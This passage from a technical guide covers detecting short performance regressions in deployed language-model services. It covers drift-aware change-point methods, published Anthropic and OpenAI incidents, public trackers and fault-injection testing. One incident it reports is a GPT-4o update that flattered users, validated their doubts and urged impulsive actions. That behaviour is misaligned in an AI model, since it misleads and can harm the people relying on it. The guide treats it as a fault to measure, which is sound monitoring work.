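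### Finding an abrupt drop on a drifting baseline

Another approach is to model the drift. Ordinary change-point methods often fail when the baseline drifts. In simulations in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026), a competing method reported smooth change as a series of breaks. *Complex trend inference for high-dimensional piecewise locally stationary time series* (2024) instead applies a filter that removes noise and smooth trends but keeps jumps, then takes the largest statistic from many local tests.

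Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, model drift, correlated noise and jumps together:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + δₜ and εₜ = φεₜ₋₁ + νₜ

The level μ takes a small random step η each day, and δ is zero except at a jump. Each day's noise ε is a fraction φ of the previous day's noise plus a new random part ν. DeCAFS finds the levels and jumps that best fit the record, with a penalty for each jump. A brief regression needs two jumps, one down and one back up. For an 80-day record, the borderline penalty in the DeCAFS theory is 2 ln 80 per jump, so detecting a brief regression takes a z-value of about 4.2, almost the same as the threshold for scanning all windows.

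DeCAFS needs the variances of η and ν and the value of φ. Romano and colleagues estimate them from differences between scores k days apart, which have variance

kσ_η² + 2σ_ν²(1 − φᵏ)/(1 − φ²)

The drift term keeps growing with k, while the noise term levels off. A robust estimate of each variance limits the effect of a few jumps. But with 50 fresh tasks a day and a typical drift of one point a day, the variance rises only from 98 at one day to 112 at 15 days, and an 80-day record is too short to measure this increase reliably. Running the same tasks every day would reduce the noise.

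In Romano and colleagues' simulations, DeCAFS was more accurate than methods that ignored drift, but every method got worse as the drift became faster. Fast drift is also hard to tell from strongly correlated noise. Their consistency theorem assumes that each period between jumps takes up a fixed share of the record as the record grows, so it doesn't guarantee that DeCAFS will detect a three-day regression in an 80-day record.

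Steady drift is the easier kind to handle once the service has recovered. If the team compares the three faulty days with the ten days before and the ten days after, any straight-line trend cancels out. The expected z-value is then 4.6, compared with 5.0 for a known, constant baseline.

Erratic drift doesn't cancel, and it limits how much distant days can help. The table shows how it affects detection of the 20-point, three-day drop, assuming 50 tasks a day, independent noise, known variances and a long record. The power figures are for a scan of three-day windows in 80 days after the service recovers.

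| Typical daily drift | Typical movement in 30 days | Expected z-value on day 43 | Expected z-value after recovery | Power after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 5.0 | 5.0 | 96% |
| 0.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.5 | 4.7 | 93% |
| 1 point | 5.5 points | 4.1 | 4.5 | 89% |
| 2 points | 11 points | 3.4 | 4.0 | 79% |
| 3 points | 16 points | 2.9 | 3.7 | 67% |
| 5 points | 27 points | 2.3 | 3.1 | 44% |

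The drop can still be identified about 80% of the time with erratic drift of up to 2 points a day. A live monitor can tolerate less drift, because on day 43 it can't yet use the recovery to distinguish a fault from drift. Adding tasks helps only until drift becomes the main source of uncertainty. Even with perfectly precise scores, a short drop has to be about 2.9 times the typical daily drift to be detected 80% of the time.

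## Judging a monitor by recorded incidents and injected faults

The running example assumes a 20-point drop on every task. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the dates of several real faults, and sometimes the share of requests affected, but rarely how far performance fell. A team can still work out how large a drop each fault would have had to cause for a local test to catch it. But these incidents are a biased sample, because faults that nobody noticed are never published. A team should therefore also test its monitor on faults it injects itself.

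### Published incidents

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025. The first sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long ones, starting on 5 August with about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

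Two more faults came from software that Anthropic deployed on 25 and 26 August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The other could remove the most probable next token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. This was probably the fault that corrupted output, since that fault affected Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August.

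Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026. The first reduced how much the models reasoned by default, to shorten waiting times. The second was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made Claude Code keep deleting it on every later turn. The third added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

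OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, then began a rollback on 28 April that took about 24 hours.

| Fault | Dates | Share of traffic | Evaluations | How it came to light |
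|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Missed it | User reports |
| Corrupted output | 25–28 August (Opus 4 and 4.1), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Not published | Missed it | Investigation after user reports |
| Lost tokens | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3, suspected) | Not published | Missed it | Investigation and user reports |
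| Less reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users on the default setting | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted | User feedback |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Did not reproduce it at first | User reports |
| Length limits | 16–20 April 2026 | Claude Code with three models | No regression before release, a 3% drop on one broader evaluation later | Tests after user reports |
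| Sycophancy | 24–29 April 2025 | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT once the rollout was complete | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy | User feedback and internal signals |

Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in the 2025 incidents, and that its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports were better at revealing the faults, but slow. The first reports, in early August, looked like normal variation, and when complaints spiked on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. A release log for the S test should therefore include routing changes as well as new models and prompts.

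### Could a local test have caught them?

The next table shows how the running example's monitor would perform on these faults, assuming 50 fresh tasks a day, a known usual pass rate of 58% and binomial noise. One task's result has a standard deviation of 49.4 points, so a drop of θ points over N tasks has an expected z-value of θ√N/49.4. The fourth column gives the power of a one-sided 5% test if the team knows the fault's dates. The last column gives the power of a scan that tries every window of the fault's length in an 80-day record.

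| Fault | Drop in the overall score | Tasks during the fault | Power with dates known | Power of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, to 29 August | 0.16 points (assumed: 20 points on 0.8% of requests) | 1,200 | 6% | under 1% |
| Wrong servers, 29 August to 4 September | 3.2 points (assumed: 20 points on 16% throughout) | 300 | 30% | 2% |
| Corrupted output, Opus 4.1 | 5 points (assumed) | 100 | 26% | 1% |
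| Less reasoning | 3 points (assumed) | 1,700 | 80% | 28% |
| Deleted reasoning | 0 points (assumed: no task resumes an idle session) | 750 | 5% | under 1% |
| Length limits | 3 points (assumed: same drop as on the broader evaluation) | 200 | 22% | 1% |
| Sycophancy | 0 points (assumed: programming unaffected) | 150 | 5% | under 1% |

The scan would probably have missed all of these faults. Even with the dates known, the test would probably have caught only the reduction in reasoning, a deliberate change by Anthropic that lasted 34 days.

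The early routing fault affected too small a share of requests to be detected with any realistic number of tasks. Even with the dates known, a test would need about 590,000 tasks over the 24 days before the load-balancing change to reach 80% power. If every misrouted request had failed, the overall drop would still have been 0.46 points, and the test would have needed about 70,000 tasks.

Testing each group of servers separately would have been far more effective. If misrouted requests did lose 20 points, a paired comparison of 50 short tasks on both types of server would have had an expected z-value of about 4.5 after one day, using the 10% flip rate assumed earlier. But the tasks have to take the same route as users' requests, because a benchmark on a separate test system would have missed this fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

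Sticky routing also makes the noise less regular. Suppose all 50 daily tasks share one route and 16% of routes lead to the wrong servers. The score then falls by the full 20 points on some days and not at all on others. The chance of at least one bad run in six days is 65%. Starting each task in a new session makes the measurement steadier.

The Opus 4.1 degradation is hard to detect mainly because it was short. It lasted 56.5 hours, a period that contains two daily runs about 65% of the time and three otherwise. With two runs, the scan has 80% power only if the pass rate drops by about 20 points. Anthropic described the users who saw foreign characters as a small subset, so the real drop was probably much smaller than that.

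A check for unexpected characters would have suited this fault better. Assume that one English answer in 1,000 contained them during the fault, compared with one in 100,000 normally. Fifty tasks a day would have had only about an 11% chance of producing any such answer over the 56.5 hours. A program that checked live answers in batches of 10,000 would find ten per batch on average during the fault. An alarm at three or more would detect the fault 99.7% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per batch. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

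A useful test for the bug that deleted reasoning would start a task, simulate an idle hour and then continue for several turns. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger the bug, however many times the team runs it. The bug also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. A monitor of cache misses could therefore have raised an alarm even though the pass rate on ordinary tasks was normal.

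Of the faults here, only the length limits have a published estimate of the loss, a 3% drop. Anthropic does not say whether this means percentage points, and it gives no sample size. It found the drop after trying a broader set of evaluations, which raises the chance that one of them fell by luck. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck less likely.

If the loss was 3 points, a live monitor would need about 420 fresh tasks a day to detect it with 80% power in four days, even with the dates known. Since the team controls the prompt, it would do better to run the same tasks with and without the new instruction before release. About 690 paired tasks would be enough if the result changes on 10% of them. If 3% means three per cent of a 58% pass rate, or 1.7 points, the test would need about 2,000. Testing before release would also provide a baseline for Opus 4.7,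 which had no earlier scores because it launched on the same day as the prompt change.

Sycophancy had to be scored separately. Suppose the share of sycophantic answers rose from 10% to 20% on a test of 50 prompts a day. With three days of answers, a test that used the known release date would detect the change about 96% of the time, and the scan would detect it about 76% of the time. Running 500 prompts before release would have given an expected z-value above 7.

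Monitoring thumbs-up ratings would not have been a substitute. The users in OpenAI's small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had used ratings as a reward signal in training, so the fault could have raised ratings instead of lowering them. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

### MarginLab and the fault of January 2026

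MarginLab runs an independent tracker of Claude Code on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A user called qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, quotes the tracker's statement that it always uses the latest Claude Code release and the best available model. The tracker therefore tests what a developer would use, but a new release can change the score for reasons unrelated to a fault.

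The tracker runs 50 tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 13.8 points over a day (50 runs), 4.8 over a week (350 runs) or 2.3 over a month (1,400 runs). For a 58% pass rate, the binomial formula gives 13.7, 5.2 and 2.6 points. The daily threshold is close to the formula's, but the weekly and monthly ones are somewhat too low to account for simple pass/fail noise.

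In late January 2026, the tracker's 30-day score showed a significant fall of about 4 points, according to a post by qwesr123 in a Hacker News discussion that the news reader frontpage reproduces. A member of the Claude Code team thanked the poster and said the team had introduced a fault on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The numbers don't support the conclusion that the tracker had caught this fault.

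A 4-point fall in a 30-day mean requires a total shortfall of 4 × 30 = 120 points. If the fault affected two daily runs, each would have to fall by 60 points, which is impossible from a usual pass rate of 58%. If it affected three, each would have to fall by 40 points, to 18%. The product would have nearly collapsed, and each day's drop would have been almost three times the daily threshold.

A 20-point drop (assumed) would explain only 1.3 points of the monthly fall if it affected two daily runs, or 2.0 points if it affected three. Most of the rest must have come from a longer decline, a change in the test or chance. By the binomial formula, a 4-point fall over 1,500 task runs is 3.1 standard errors. That drops to 2.2 if the baseline also came from 30 days of scores (assumed), and to 1.8 if there were also 5 points of extra day-to-day variation (assumed). Repeating the same tasks would reduce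 the noise and strengthen the evidence, while checking daily, weekly and monthly scores every day would weaken it.

The scores for 26, 27 and 28 January would be better evidence than the monthly mean. Because the dates came from Anthropic, a team could test just those days without correcting for a search across dates. With 100 tasks, the test has 80% power for a drop of about 12 points. The acknowledgement proves only that a fault occurred near the time of the alarm, because Anthropic did not explain how it found the fault.

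In the frontpage discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended that the tracker run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If 20% of tasks have an uncertain result, as assumed earlier, running all 300 tasks five times a day would reduce the noise in the daily score from 3.2 points to about 0.6. The tracker's developers estimated that 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so 1,500 tasks a day would cost $3,000 to $4,500.

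### AI Stupid Level's detectors and their false alarms

AI Stupid Level is a public website that tests models repeatedly to detect declines. As of 8 November 2026, its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* listed 25 models, each with separate Page–Hinkley detectors (a version of Page's CUSUM) for coding, reasoning and tool use. The coding tests run every four hours, and the others run daily.

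Each detector runs on daily medians with an allowance of 0.01. It raises an alarm when its total passes 0.30 for coding or reasoning. For tool use, the total must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs. The detectors need ten days of medians before they can raise an alarm, and they restart when the test changes.

Assuming the detectors use scores between 0 and 1, a 20-point drop adds about 0.19 a day. The coding detector should raise an alarm on the second day of the running example's fault. The tool-use detector first passes 0.50 on the third day, so it could not raise an alarm until two days after the fault had ended. A three-day fault has to be about 11 points deep to reach the coding threshold in time, or slightly deeper because the fault also lowers the running mean.

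Daily medians can also hide a shorter fault. With six coding runs a day, the median is the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. If an eight-hour fault lowers the scores of two runs, the other four still determine the median, which hardly changes.

An hourly test is meant to catch such sudden drops. It uses two fixed problems with two attempts each, and compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week. It raises an alarm when the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the difference has a p-value below 1%. When AI Stupid Level injected a fall from 100 to 50 into its recorded scores, the test caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 87%. The injected drop was also very large and started from a perfect score, so the result doesn't show how well the test finds a 20-point drop in a noisy series.

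*Measuring change. Informing decisions* (AI Stupid Level, 2026) provides the best published evidence on false alarms. In 1,332 model-days of monitoring, the Page–Hinkley detector raised seven alarms that nothing else corroborated, or one per 190 model-days. With only seven alarms, the 95% interval is wide, from about one per 90 model-days to one per 470. At one per 190, a board of 25 models would have about 48 such alarms a year.

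AI Stupid Level warns that this is not a validated false alarm rate, because an uncorroborated alarm might have found a real fault. It recorded no confirmed degradation in the same period, so the data can't show what share of real faults the detector catches. The coding suite has also changed since then, from ten tasks with five attempts each to seven tasks with seven attempts each in the November version. Anyone relying on the current detectors can check the separate false-alarm measurements linked from the site.

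There are other reasons to be cautious about the site's records. AI Stupid Level lists more than 1,600 change points and incidents, and it has retracted 492 incidents. Its change points from before 13 September 2026 came from a series that mixed different test suites. In January 2026, lmmx published a code review written by Claude Code in *How AI Stupid Meter Detects LLM Degradation*. The code quoted there adds the latest score to the previous total and then subtracts that total, so the alarm depended only on the latest score. The review is a weak source, and the site has since changed its method, but a few lines of algebra confirm the problem in the quoted code.

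### Injecting faults on purpose

A team can measure its monitor's detection rate by creating faults at known times. *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for language-model services. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. This first version, from August 2026, is an individual's work that the IETF has not endorsed. It is intended as information rather than a standard, and it expires on 12 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A companion draft, *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, defines the terms and expires the same day.

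For each combination of fault type, size, pattern over time and request rate, the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the monitor's settings and decide which signal counts as a detection.
2. Run the healthy service for at least ten times the monitor's averaging window, and record the mean and standard deviation of the score.
3. Introduce a fault of known size and record the time, without giving the monitor any other signal.
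4. Wait for an alarm, or for a time limit of at least twenty averaging windows.
5. Remove the fault and wait until the scores and alerts have returned to normal.
6. Repeat until there are at least twenty trials.

In step 4 of the procedure, the fault stays in place until the monitor raises an alarm or time runs out, so a slow monitor can score well. For brief regressions, the procedure should instead end the fault after a fixed time and count only alarms raised before then as timely. It can count later alarms separately, since they still help the team find the cause.

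The procedure is also very slow for daily monitors. Testing 20 three-day faults, each followed by seven quiet days, would take 200 days for a single setting. If the monitor uses a 28-day rolling baseline with a two-day gap, each quiet period has to last about 30 days to clear the fault from the baseline, and the test would take almost two years.

The practical solution is to inject most faults into recorded scores. To lower a 58% pass rate to 38%, a program can change each recorded pass to a failure with probability 20/58, or 34%. For a fault that affects 16% of traffic, it first selects 16% of the tasks at random. For sticky routing, it should select whole sessions instead, because the bad results will cluster by session.

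A team can run thousands of such replays in minutes, and twenty trials give only a rough estimate. If the monitor detects 16 of 20 faults, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 3 points takes about 680 trials. Using too few trials is an even bigger problem when the team searches for the smallest fault the monitor detects 80% of the time, which Gaikwad suggests doing by repeatedly halving a range of sizes. A fault with a true detection rate of only 70% would pass a 20-trial check about 24% of the time.

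A team should continue this search below the draft's limit of twice the standard deviation of the healthy score, which is 14 points in the running example. The draft stops there on the grounds that smaller faults look like normal variation, but a monitor that combines several days can detect some of them. The scan, for example, has 80% power to detect an 11-point drop over ten days. The team should report a fault's duration along with its size.

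Replays test the detection rule but not whether a fault reaches the tasks and changes their scores, which did not happen in several published incidents. The team also needs to inject some real faults into a test copy of the service, for example by sending requests to the wrong server pool, deleting a session's history or adding a harmful line to the system prompt. The copy must be separate from live traffic so that users don't get the bad answers.

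Real injections can also reveal when another part of the system hides a fault, an effect Gaikwad calls boundary masking. For example, suppose a fault breaks 30% of JSON answers, and the application retries each broken answer once. If the retries fail independently, only 9% of users' requests fail, and the masking is 1 − 9/30 = 70%. A monitor that checks only the final answers then has to detect a 9-point rise in failures. Users also wait longer for the retried answers.

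The draft requires each fault's actual size to be within 10% of its intended size. Confirming a 20-point drop to within 2 points takes about 2,300 tasks, far more than a small monitor runs. Controlling the drop directly is easier, for example by replacing a fixed share of passing answers with failing ones.

### Replaying clean periods

Detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate for the same settings. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper on monitoring machine-learning systems, argues that researchers often test detectors on artificial changes and overlook the false alarms that build up under continuous use. Gaikwad's draft requires counting false alarms over a fault-free period at least as long as the total time under injected faults.

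That minimum is too short for a monitor that should rarely raise a false alarm. Twenty faults of three days each add up to 60 days. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 60 clean days, the team can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about one per 20 days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 930 days, the team would need about 2,800 clean days without an alarm.

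Data from several models or slices can supply some of those days if the models or slices don't share the same disturbances. The team can also build longer records by drawing whole weeks at random from past scores, which preserves weekly cycles and most of the correlation between days. But these records won't include any type of bad day that didn't occur in the original few months.

Real records matter here because ordinary variation can be much larger than a formula predicts. Across 49 models, AI Stupid Level found a standard deviation of 2.8 points between scores within a day, but 8.4 points between daily medians. If the hourly scores had been independent, the medians would have varied by less than a point. Changes in the models or tests may explain some of the difference, but a threshold based only on within-day noise would still have raised far too many alarms.

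The team should choose its thresholds on one part of the record and count false alarms on another. AI Stupid Level chose its current thresholds by trying different values on its score history, so a false alarm rate measured on that history would probably be too low. The team also has to decide how to count repeated alarms. AgentStatus, another public monitor, recorded 1,540,508 drift events in 30 days, but one long regression could produce hundreds of them. A simple rule is to count successive alarms as one until the score has stayed normal for a fixed number of days.

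### A results table to fill in

The first four rows below are calculations, not trial results. They use the running example and Page's CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The team should replace them with its own results and fill in the remaining rows.

| Fault | Drop on affected tasks | Duration | Share of traffic | Trials | Alarm before the fault ended | Day of alarm, median and 95th percentile |
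|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | – | – | Calculated | One false alarm per 930 days | – |
| General drop | 20 points | 3 days | 100% | Calculated | 92% | 2 and 3 |
| General drop | 20 points | 1 day | 100% | Calculated | 6% | 1 and 1 |
| General drop | 20 points | 3 days | 16% | Calculated | under 1% | – |
| None, clean replay | 0 points | ___ days | – | ___ | ___ false alarms | – |
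| General drop | ___ | 6 hours | 100% | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| General drop | ___ | 10 days | 100% | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Wrong server pool | ___ | ___ | 1% | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Wrong server pool | ___ | ___ | 16% | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Broken output format | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| History lost after an idle hour | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Harmful system prompt | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ |

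The delays cover only the faults that the monitor detected in time, so they need to appear beside the detection rate.

Along with the table, the team should record the number of tasks a day, the healthy mean and noise, the thresholds, the grader's version, the rule for merging alarms, and which rows come from replays and which from real injections. Gaikwad's draft allows a shorter series of trials for screening, but not as a result under its full method. Results from one service don't apply to another with different traffic or noise.

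A published table could help an attacker, since it shows how much damage the monitor would miss. A team may therefore want to share the exact detection limits only with its operators and auditors.

After a real incident, the team should save the scores and add them to its replays. *Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026), an Internet-Draft about computer networks, similarly recommends rerunning a revised detector on the data that led to an earlier alert. If a revision catches the last incident, the team should also rerun it on the clean replays to check whether it raises more false alarms.
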